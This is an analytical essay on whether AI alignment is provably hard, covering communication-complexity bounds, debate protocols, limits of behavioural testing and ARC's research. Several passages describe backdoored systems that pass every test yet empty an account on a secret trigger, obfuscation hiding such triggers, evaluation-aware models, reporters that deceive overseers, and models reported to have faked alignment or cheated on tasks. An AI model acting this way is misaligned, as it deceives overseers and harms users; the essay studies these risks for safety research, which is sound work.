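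Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating the probability that a bridge will last 50 years. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates after hearing the other. Aaronson proved that within 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this takes at most 1,000 messages, however much each has read about the bridge.

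The proof follows the average square of their estimates. Rational people can't predict which way new evidence will move them, so evidence spreads their estimates out without changing the average. If an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. As long as the probability that Alice and Bob differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². It can't rise above 1, so they must agree before sending 1/(δε²) messages.

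Aaronson's lower bound is much smaller. If Alice and Bob each hold a random whole number and want to estimate the average of the two, each must tell the other roughly the first log₂(1/ε) binary digits of their number. For ε = 0.001 that is about ten digits each, while the upper bound is more than a million messages. Aaronson left open whether the number of bits needed ever grows like a power of 1/ε.

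People can agree in this sense without being right. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Both say 50 percent, so they agree before communicating, although their two results together would give the answer.

### Many agents and many goals

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends Aaronson's setting to more goals and drops the assumption that agents share a prior. It considers N agents, both people and AI systems, and M tasks. A task is something the agents have to score in the same way, such as honesty or privacy. Each task has D possible situations, called states, and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with partial knowledge of the state and exchange messages. The paper defines alignment as reaching agreement, which means that for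 every task and every pair of agents, the two agents' estimates of the score differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi's most general lower bound is of order M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. It is unconditional, so the refutations of October 2026 don't affect it, and it covers every way of communicating, even between agents with unlimited computing power. But it is a worst-case result, showing only that some objectives and priors require this much communication. Real human values may or may not resemble them.

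A stronger lower bound, of order M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, also depends on D and on the prior distance ν, which measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. If one agent thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent and another thinks it is 55 percent, the distance is 0.1, because they differ by 0.05 on rain and by 0.05 on no rain. The bound also holds without assumptions about computation, but only for agents who first construct a shared prior in one particular way and whose beliefs shift by at most a fixed factor with each bit they receive.

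Nayebi's algorithm also gives an upper bound. For each task, the agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some shared prior, adopt that prior, and then follow a version of Aaronson's method. This takes at most order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is now the chance of failing on any task.

In this example, two people and one AI system must agree on five objectives, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.1. Fifty yes-or-no facts describe each situation, so there are 2⁵⁰ states. If only five facts affect the score and the agents know which five, they can treat the task as having 32 states. The table ignores constant factors.

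| | 32 states | 2⁵⁰ states |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every method | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Lower bound for the restricted methods | 440 bits | 5 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Upper bound | 2.7 × 10¹¹ messages | 5 × 10¹⁶ messages |

Even with 10,000 objectives, the lower bound that holds for every method would be only 600,000 bits here, about as much as a short book, while developers train language models on trillions of words. The bound grows in proportion to the number of values, which complexity theorists normally call easy, although Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. It becomes exponential only if the number of values is exponential, for example if every state needs its own objective. Nobody has shown that human values are that numerous, and people can usually guess many of someone's values from a few.

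The factor N² also calls for caution, because Nayebi gets it by multiplying the communication needed for two agents by the number of pairs, and one message can help many pairs at once. If ten people want to know their average age, nine can tell the tenth their ages and the tenth can send back the average, which takes 18 messages for 45 pairs. Aaronson proved that when N agents share a prior and talk to one coordinator, the number of messages grows only in proportion to N, for fixed ε and δ. If quadratic growth in communication is ever unavoidable at fixed accuracy, it must come from differences between priors.

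### Where the exponential cost comes from

The huge numbers in the table come from D. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and agents who must first construct a complete shared prior have to settle their differences over every state.

Agreement seems to take far more steps when agents have limited computing power and must estimate each other's beliefs by sampling imagined situations. Nayebi calculates an example with two agents, one task, a shared prior, and the very loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2, in which the number of sampling and scoring steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, which has to make the conversation statistically hard to tell from one between perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that agreement needs anything like that many steps. Aaronson, whose method it extends, expected that people could improve it considerably.

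Nayebi proves one exponential lower bound for limited agents, again for methods that rely on sampling. Two agents have the same beliefs except about one very rare state, and they can't discover the difference until that state turns up in a sample. If there are D states and the rare one has probability about e^(−D), they need on the order of e^D samples, or about 10⁴³ for just 100 states.

It isn't clear how much this matters for agreement as Nayebi defines it. A state that rare changes the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most about its own probability, so two agents who differ only about that state already agree to within any ordinary ε. The bound is more worrying if the rare state is a catastrophe that people care about in its own right, but the agents could then make it a separate task and examine it directly instead of waiting for it to come up by chance.

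That is close to Nayebi's advice, which is to agree on a small set of objectives, concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety, and use whatever structure a task has. For the small set, Nayebi proposes the ranked list of safety rewards in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The paper also concludes that reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable". The theorem shows only that sampling misses rare states. The conclusion about reward hacking also requires assuming that the scores in some of those states are wrong and that the system will find and exploit them.

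Agents can also save effort by agreeing on less. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) considers agents who share a prior and have beliefs about many quantities, but tell each other only which action they would choose. They approximately agree after order 1/(εδ) rounds, however many quantities there are. Often an AI system only needs to choose an action that people accept, without agreeing with all their beliefs about it.

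*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, argues for a different trade-off. It claims that no system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can at once represent diverse human values, stay robust to attacks and new situations, and need only polynomial amounts of data and computing. Even if this is right, it applies only to one family of training methods.

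### "The Alignment Trap"

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that five independent mathematical arguments each show that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. In the paper, a policy turns each input into an output, and a harm function gives each output a number from 0 upwards. A policy is perfectly safe if the harm is zero for every input, and its alignment error is the share of inputs on which it does any harm. Yao argues that society will tolerate less error as systems become more capable of causing damage, and suggests one in a billion as a requirement.

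The first argument is that safe policies have measure zero among all settings of a neural network's weights, so a random setting has no chance of being safe. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings being infinitely thin, but a region can have volume even if its boundary has none, just as a disc has area although its edge has none. Suppose a network has a single weight w, multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by w, and does harm only if the result exceeds 1. Every w up to 1 is safe, so if w can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, three quarters of the settings are safe.

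Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 percent) had a probability of harm below 1 percent. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

Yao then argues that training will almost never reach such a thin set. This doesn't follow even if the set is thin, because training isn't a random path. If a program repeatedly adjusts w to reduce (w − 3)², it converges to w = 3, a single point that a random path would miss.

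The second argument concerns verification, and its main theorem is more solid. Given a logical formula, we can build a policy that reads values for the formula's variables and does harm exactly when those values make the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all values. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can decide for every policy whether it is perfectly safe.

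Yao extends this theorem to approximate safety only when the tolerated error is smaller than the smallest possible nonzero error, which is 2⁻ᵐ for inputs of m bits, counted equally. With a tolerated error of one in a billion, the condition holds only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million of those. Yao says that a one-in-a-billion requirement falls inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, but the region shrinks as m grows, so the requirement is further outside it for more complex systems.

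If we know how likely each input is, we can estimate the error by testing. Three billion random tests without any harm would give 95 percent confidence that the error is below one in a billion, however long the inputs are. The number of tests needed to show that the error is below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is large but not exponential. But it could still be too large. Yao points out that at 1,000 decisions a second, an error of one in a billion means a failure every 11.6 days, so people might demand a far smaller error than anyone could test for.

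Yao anticipates the objection that typical cases may be easier, and replies that a capable system with bad goals would search for the rare inputs that let it cause harm. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input. However, the hardness theorem is also about the worst policy, and Yao's reply gives no reason to think the policies developers build are among the hardest to verify. Developers can choose designs that are easier to check, a point CSER's researchers made about undecidability.

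The other three arguments are weaker:

- **Data.** To learn about a one-in-a-million disaster from random experience, a system needs on the order of a million examples. This is true, but pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators. Yao's second theorem about learning assumes that safe policies have measure zero, so it isn't independent of the first argument.
- **Information.** Yao claims that real-world safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store. The paper assumes this about the rules and doesn't derive it. A related theorem says that safe behaviour is extremely rare if only one function is safe, for example the one that always outputs 0. But anyone can write that function in one line.
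- **Training.** Yao claims that improving capability generally makes safety worse, because capability rewards broad patterns and safety requires sharp exceptions. This is a hypothesis that experiments could test, and the paper supports it with a short verbal argument.

Yao presents all five as confirming a paradox, which is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, but would need the full list to produce enough training examples. The same reasoning would show that no network can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. But networks do learn to recognise cats well from incomplete examples, although not perfectly. So the paradox is at most an argument against perfect safety.

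Some results that limit automated filters are also conditional, in their case on cryptographic assumptions.

### Checking by debate

Other theorems show that checking can take surprisingly little computation. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of them defend opposite answers in a debate, with a human judge picking the winner. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do polynomial-time checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

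For example, suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a position in Othello on a large board. The judge can't examine every way the game might continue. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to see who won. If White can force a win, the debater who says so will win the game whatever the opponent does. Since Othello is PSPACE-complete, we can translate any problem in PSPACE into a contest of this kind.

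Debate also applies to the verification problem in "The Alignment Trap". If a policy does harm on some input, one debater names that input and the judge checks it with a single test. But the debater has to find the input first, which could take exponential time. Debate therefore moves the hard part of the problem from the judge to the debaters, and the 2018 theorem assumes that they can solve it.

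In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced a form of debate that is computationally feasible for both sides. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the debaters in the version with cross-examination need only polynomial time, and the judge consults human judgement fewer times than the computation has steps.

Suppose a debater claims to have added up a million numbers correctly and writes down every running total. If the final answer is wrong, at least one total doesn't follow from the one before. The opponent can point to it, and the judge only has to check that one addition. An honest debater only needs to do the sum, not search through every possible argument.

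Some steps may be questions put to people, whose answers vary. The debater then claims, for instance, that 60 percent of people would approve a certain step, and if the opponent disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. It takes roughly 10,000 answers to tell 60 percent from 61 percent reliably. The method is therefore practical only if small errors in these percentages don't change the final answer much, a condition theorists call stability.

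These guarantees also assume that the question can be broken into a manageable number of steps, and that people's answers to those steps are good enough to define the right overall answer. Nayebi objects that debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge. If people are consistently wrong about a certain kind of step, a debate will reproduce their mistake.

### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

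The opponent must also be able to find the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that each look 99.9 percent likely to be true. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but whichever step she challenges will probably turn out to be correct, so she loses.

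Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the second estimates the probability that each is true instead of identifying the false one. In the example, the second debater can answer 99.9 percent for every step. If the steps are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are true is then about 37 percent, so she can doubt the conclusion without knowing where the error is. The first debater has to show that one of her estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

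This method also requires stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. The example is unstable because raising each estimate from 99.9 to 100 percent, a difference a judge can hardly measure, would raise the probability of the conclusion from 37 to 100 percent. The guarantee covers only claims for which the honest side can find a stable argument, so it may not cover a true claim whose only known proof is a long, fragile chain of such judgements.

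### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to look at. For a function that a circuit with s gates can compute, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. This is because one debater can write down the value of every gate, and if the claimed output is wrong, some gate's value doesn't match its inputs. The opponent names that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more bits, the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit with a billion gates, the total is about 33 bits.

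They also prove that the judge needs to read only order log n bits for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, the class that debate can decide efficiently. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of extra information that depends only on the length of the input. For any function that depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least order log n bits. These figures include only what the judge reads. The debaters may write a very long transcript, and in the hardest cases they may need exponential time to decide what to put in it.

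Proving that the judge in a debate must read many more bits than this would be difficult. If some problem in P required the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits, the upper bound would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The record lower bound, from 2022, is 3.1n, so proving that even this small increase is necessary would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

However, there are limits when the judge has to rely on human answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) improves the protocol for questions with stable breakdowns and links its cost to block sensitivity. Block sensitivity is roughly the largest number of non-overlapping groups of smaller answers where changing any one group would change the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be true, and they are, changing any single step overturns it, so the block sensitivity is 1,000. If it needs only a majority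 and 900 steps are true, 400 of them have to change to overturn it. The 900 true steps contain only two non-overlapping groups of that size, so the block sensitivity is 2.

A conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence therefore takes much less work to check than one that depends on every step in an argument. Li proves that for each question in this class, no protocol can do better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To beat this bound, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers.

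## What a proof that alignment is hard for every method would need

All the known theorems about alignment, including Li's bound on debate, leave developers some way to avoid the difficulty. To rule out every such way, a theorem would need to show, roughly, that any process for designing AI systems that uses less than a stated amount of resources will very probably fail to produce a system that is both aligned and useful. Nobody has proved anything like this. Such a statement could even be true but unprovable, like the statements about complex strings that Chaitin's theorem covers.

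### Five conditions

The theorem needs a definition of success that people accept. If the definition is too strict, for example requiring zero harm on every possible input, failing to meet it may not matter. A definition that only rules out harm is too weak, because a program that never outputs anything would satisfy it. The definition therefore has to include usefulness, for example by requiring the system to do certain tasks about as well as an unaligned system could with similar resources.

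The theorem must also apply to designing systems, not only to testing them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. A student can still write merge sort and prove that it works, because the student chooses the program.

The hardness has to apply to the systems people would build, at the sizes they would build them. A lower bound that takes effect only for networks with more weights than there are atoms in the universe wouldn't show that any network people could build is hard to align.

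A proof would have to count the research needed to find an aligned system's weights, because if such a system exists, a trivial program can print them. Years of human labour would be a poor unit for this research. If a theorem showed that alignment takes 100,000 researcher-years, a thousand people would need a century, but a million AI agents that worked at human speed and could divide up the work would need about five weeks.

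A lower bound would have to count computing steps and experiments, whoever or whatever carries them out, because AI systems can now do some alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic had AI systems develop training methods to correct ten known alignment failures, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to do the same. The best AI-developed methods beat the human ones, and starting the AI systems off with human ideas didn't improve their results. These failures were well understood and had benchmarks to measure success, so the experiment is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has defined yet.

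Finally, the theorem has to rule out easier substitutes, such as allowing rare errors, which simplifies comparing strings, and using debates, which save a judge from reading a whole computation. Developers can also use a system more narrowly. If an AI only writes mathematical proofs and a separate program checks each one, people can rely on the proofs that pass without knowing the AI's goals.

These conditions are demanding, but Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem about a circuit for deciding sentences meets nearly all of them. It defines success exactly, covers every Boolean circuit and applies at a specific size, and no amount of research can get round it. The theorems about alignment meet fewer of the conditions.

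| Type of theorem | Definition people accept? | Every design? | Systems people would build? | Cost it counts | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability (Rice, Alfonseca and colleagues) | no, "harm" has no exact definition | no, only tests | no, arbitrary programs | holds at any cost | approve only systems with a safety proof |
| Hardness of verification (Yao) | no, zero harm on every input | no, only tests | no, worst-case policies | checking time | accept rare errors and test at random |
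| Inferring goals from behaviour (Armstrong and Mindermann) | partly | no, only inference from behaviour | yes | holds at any cost | make assumptions about how people choose |
| Shutdown (Thornley) | partly, covers only shutdown | no, only agents with certain preferences | disputed | holds at any cost | give up complete preferences |
| Combining rankings (Arrow) | no, few people insist on all the conditions | only rules that use rankings | partly, some sets of rankings cause no conflict | holds at any cost | ask how strongly people feel |
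| Communication (Nayebi) | partly, agreement isn't alignment | every way of communicating | no, worst-case objectives | bits exchanged | agree on fewer objectives |

Better research can't get around the theorems that hold however many resources are used, but only because they rule out something quite specific, which developers can often do without. The other theorems measure time spent checking or the number of messages exchanged. None of these theorems measures how much work it takes to invent a method, which is what people usually mean when they call alignment hard.

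### Tying alignment to a named hard problem

A conditional theorem would be a more modest goal. It would show that anyone who could align AI systems efficiently could also solve a problem people believe is hard, such as breaking a cipher.

Showing that users can request hard tasks doesn't prove that alignment is hard, because a system can be aligned without being able to do what the user wants. Suppose the user wants the prime factors of a 600-digit number. Alignment would be at least as hard as factoring if an aligned system had to find them, but a system that honestly answers "I can't do this" is also aligned. It only lacks the ability to factor the number, which an unaligned system would lack too.

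The reduction therefore has to separate alignment from capability. It would need to turn each instance of the hard problem into a design task that an unaligned system could do within some budget, but any aligned system that did the task within that budget would reveal the solution to that instance. Yao's reduction doesn't do this, because it turns a formula into a finished policy for someone to check.

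The choice of assumption would matter too. A theorem based on P ≠ NP would probably show only that some design tasks are hard, and those tasks might look nothing like real ones. An average-case assumption from cryptography would be more useful, because a theorem based on it could show that typical tasks are hard.

### Two systems that pass the same tests

It is easier to prove that one class of methods can't work. Suppose developers decide whether to release a system only by watching how it behaves in tests. System A manages payments and never moves money without approval. System B behaves exactly like A unless its input contains the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number, in which case it empties the account. The testers don't know the factors, so they never trigger it, but somebody might publish the factors years later.

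The testers choose their first question without knowing which system they have. A and B give each possible answer with the same probability, so the testers' second question is also chosen with the same probabilities for either system, and so on. However long the test continues, each possible record of it is equally likely with either system. Any rule that uses only this record therefore approves A and B equally often, so the chance of rejecting A and the chance of approving B always add up to 100 percent. For example, a rule that approves A 99 percent of the time also approves B 99 percent of the time.

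Cleverer questions, random questions and unlimited time to study the answers don't help. The reasoning resembles the proof that Alice and Bob need n + 1 bits to compare their strings. It requires no unproved assumption, only that the tests never include the trigger.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general result about "evaluation-aware" systems, whose behaviour depends on some signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the questions. Under certain assumptions about how flexible such systems are and what testers can observe, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that the system is one of multiple possible systems that would all have passed. The result doesn't require any intention to deceive. A system that has overfitted to test-like questions can look the same during the tests as one that is hiding a goal.

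The signal has to be very reliable, though. Suppose B tries to recognise tests by their style but mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use, and then misbehaves. Over 3,000 independent tests, the chance of catching it is about 95 percent, so testing can still catch a system that usually recognises tests.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem restricts only the inference from passing behavioural tests to being aligned everywhere. One bad action in a test is still enough to show that a system can misbehave, and good results can still show how it behaves in situations like those in the test.

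Several kinds of method fall outside it:

- Monitoring every output after release. A separate program can block an unapproved payment whether it comes from A or B, so nobody has to tell them apart beforehand.
- Restricting use to situations that the tests cover. If the payment system accepts only an amount and an account number in a fixed format, nobody can show it the factors.
- Using knowledge about training. If training produces systems like A 99 times as often as systems like B, the odds are still 99 to 1 after both pass the same tests. Researchers could improve these odds by changing how they train.
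- Looking inside the system. A and B behave the same in tests, but B has to contain some mechanism that recognises the factors.

### What access to the weights adds

The last of these methods has its own barrier, which depends on cryptography. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. With indistinguishability obfuscation, the standard kind, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and always behave identically. Most cryptographers believe that this kind of obfuscation exists, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

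We can use obfuscation to hide a system like B even from someone who reads all of its code. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits into 256. We take a safe program and add a rule to misbehave whenever the input contains a string that G turns into a fixed 256-bit string y. If we choose y at random, the chance that any such string exists is less than one in 10³⁸. If none exists, the new program always behaves like the safe one, so nobody can tell them apart after obfuscation.

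Now we choose a secret string s and set y to G(s), so the program misbehaves on s. But no fast method can tell G(s) from a random string, so none can tell this obfuscated program from the last one, or from the obfuscated safe program. If both cryptographic assumptions are true, no fast method of reading finished code can find every hidden behaviour.

In this argument someone obfuscates the program on purpose, which is no reason to think that ordinary training does the same. The observer also sees only the finished program, whereas one who had watched us add the rule for s would not have to find it later. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, therefore plans to record new structure in models' weights as it appears during training.

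### ARC's search for worst cases

ARC has also looked for arguments that whole families of alignment methods fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake that looks perfect on camera. The predictor needs to represent the swap to predict the video correctly, so the developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

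Two different reporters can do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, and the other calculates what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, and people can supply reliable answers only in those cases. The reporters disagree about the fake diamond because a person watching the video can't tell that it is fake.

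This resembles the case of A and B, but here the developers can also choose the training data and use the predictor's internal calculations. ARC explores whether that is enough through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. The builder's strategy must also require only slightly more resources than training the AI without a reporter.

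| Builder's strategy | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer confidently | The reporter predicts what people would believe |
| Have one person plan the tampering and label the results | The reporter works out what a person could conclude with enough thought, and nothing beyond that |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | Ordinary training may find facts that would take the assistants far more computing to explain |
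| Have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | That model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter uses the predictor's calculations as a source of random numbers |

The second strategy can penalize a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that checks every flaw a person could think of. Suppose the cameras have a hundred such software flaws, and the planner uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will say that nobody tampered with the camera, and a reporter that copied the observer would lose points. A reporter that checked all hundred flaws would get the answer right, but would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows. The last reply in the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviewed proposals from the public. When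 ARC announced the prize, it had found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*.

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, counts two outcomes as success: finding a strategy that nobody can tell a plausible failure story about, or finding a general story about why no strategy can work. He put the chance of finding such a strategy at 25 to 50 percent. He thought that worst-case alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, but that even then researchers could probably explain where the difficulty lay. A single case in which every strategy of a stated kind provably fails would play the same role as the oracles behind the relativization barrier.

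ARC's counterexamples are not theorems of this kind. A graph on which an algorithm runs slowly can be specified exactly, but a story about a future AI always leaves out details, and the omitted details can hide a contradiction. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. He later noticed that this is impossible if the computer is part of the world it simulates, although a less extreme version of the story still worked.

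The cases are also deliberately extreme. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with tidy networks of probabilities, although real neural networks are much messier. They argue that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. That is a sensible way to choose research projects, but a theorem about such cases would not show whether training produces anything like them.

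### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

More recent work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from a reason to think alignment is possible. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a version of this as a precise conjecture about circuits.

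The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and they are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about one in 1,024 would also end in ten zeros, so we would expect 1,024 such outputs. The chance of finding none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

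Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has it for a reason short enough to check. More exactly, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every circuit with the property when given a suitable hint of polynomial length, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no hint makes it accept.

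The 99 percent is essential because the existence of a verifier that rejected every circuit without the property would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. For any logical formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that flips its last n bits unless its first n bits satisfy the formula. An input ending in n zeros keeps those zeros only if it begins with a satisfying assignment, so the circuit has the property exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. The hints would then be short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, which would mean that the no answers to every problem in NP also have short proofs. ARC's verifier avoids this because it may sometimes be wrong.

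*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the conjecture closer to AI by replacing random circuits with random neural networks. They prove that very wide networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied by each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets these conditions only if a constant is subtracted from its output.

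A trained network is a similar coincidence, since it performs far better than a random one. If there is a checkable reason for this, researchers could use it to estimate how often the network would fail in ways too rare for any test to show. ARC's estimators must work without the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, so they directly address the difference between A and B.

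ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction if the conjecture is false. A refutation would fall far short of proving that alignment is hard, because it might apply only to strange circuits that no training process would produce, and other methods don't need such explanations. If the conjecture is true, the explanations exist but could still take too long to find. ARC also suspects that a true version would be independent of the usual axioms of mathematics, so researchers might have a good verifier and never be able to prove that it is good.

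### What different researchers would accept

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to claiming that alignment is intrinsically hard. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he collects impossibility results from many fields and argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. One of his examples is the order "Disobey!", which no system can obey. He places the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible, and would want that proof before anyone builds a superintelligence. He still defended this position in 2025.

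The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible, though it is reasonable to ask developers for evidence before they take an extreme risk. The "Disobey!" example shows only that no system can obey every conceivable order. Yampolskiy has compared permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can reject perpetual motion without examining each design because the laws of thermodynamics cover all of them, but nobody has found a comparable law for alignment.

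Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make an equally grim forecast without claiming that alignment is impossible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding the result, and that a serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence within months. On this view, people could discover how to align a superintelligence, and the danger is that they will build one first.

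This argument doesn't need a hardness theorem, so the lack of one doesn't count against it. It would be much weaker if researchers could explain and predict a powerful system's behavior before running it. In the discussion under Christiano's 2021 essay, one reader pointed out that most conceivable bridges would fall down, yet real ones rarely do. Another replied that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody could do the same for AI.

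Many other researchers expect roughly the present methods to be enough. Some argue that developers can prevent bad goals by not rewarding bad actions, though critics object that this assumes developers can already recognise every bad action. Christiano gives a more cautious version of this optimism in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, people will no longer be able to use existing methods to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over.

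That leaves a 70 to 80 percent chance that existing methods could work in principle, although Christiano thinks developers may still apply them badly and lose control. In a breakdown, he says, capable models might learn to pursue whatever training rewards, no matter how researchers set up the training, and people might become unable to tell their AI assistants' real warnings from false ones. These would be experimental findings about particular methods. His own backup plan is ARC's search for explanations, which he gives about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If it fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

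Success so far may be weak evidence about the harder cases. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes models in real use that pretended to be aligned, and training that produced serious misalignment after models learned to cheat on their tasks, but it still classes these as the easy version of the problem.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios: existing techniques are already nearly sufficient, a large scientific effort is needed, or safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". In the third, the company says its role would be to collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and to sound the alarm. The main sign of this scenario would be that Anthropic's techniques keep failing, and the company would have to use its methods for measuring safety to convince others of the failure.

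Anthropic would therefore accept an empirical case, which is probably the only kind available soon. But such a case has two weaknesses. Experts can fail for decades to find a solution that exists, as they did with 3SUM. Alignment failures might also not be visible. Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, which would happen if those systems behaved like B.

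Researchers can partly measure the second weakness by deliberately training models with hidden goals and counting how many of those goals other teams find. Finding no hidden goal in a new model is meaningful evidence that it has none if the teams found nearly all the planted goals, but very weak evidence if they missed most of them. In that second case, the model's good behaviour should not reassure anyone either.
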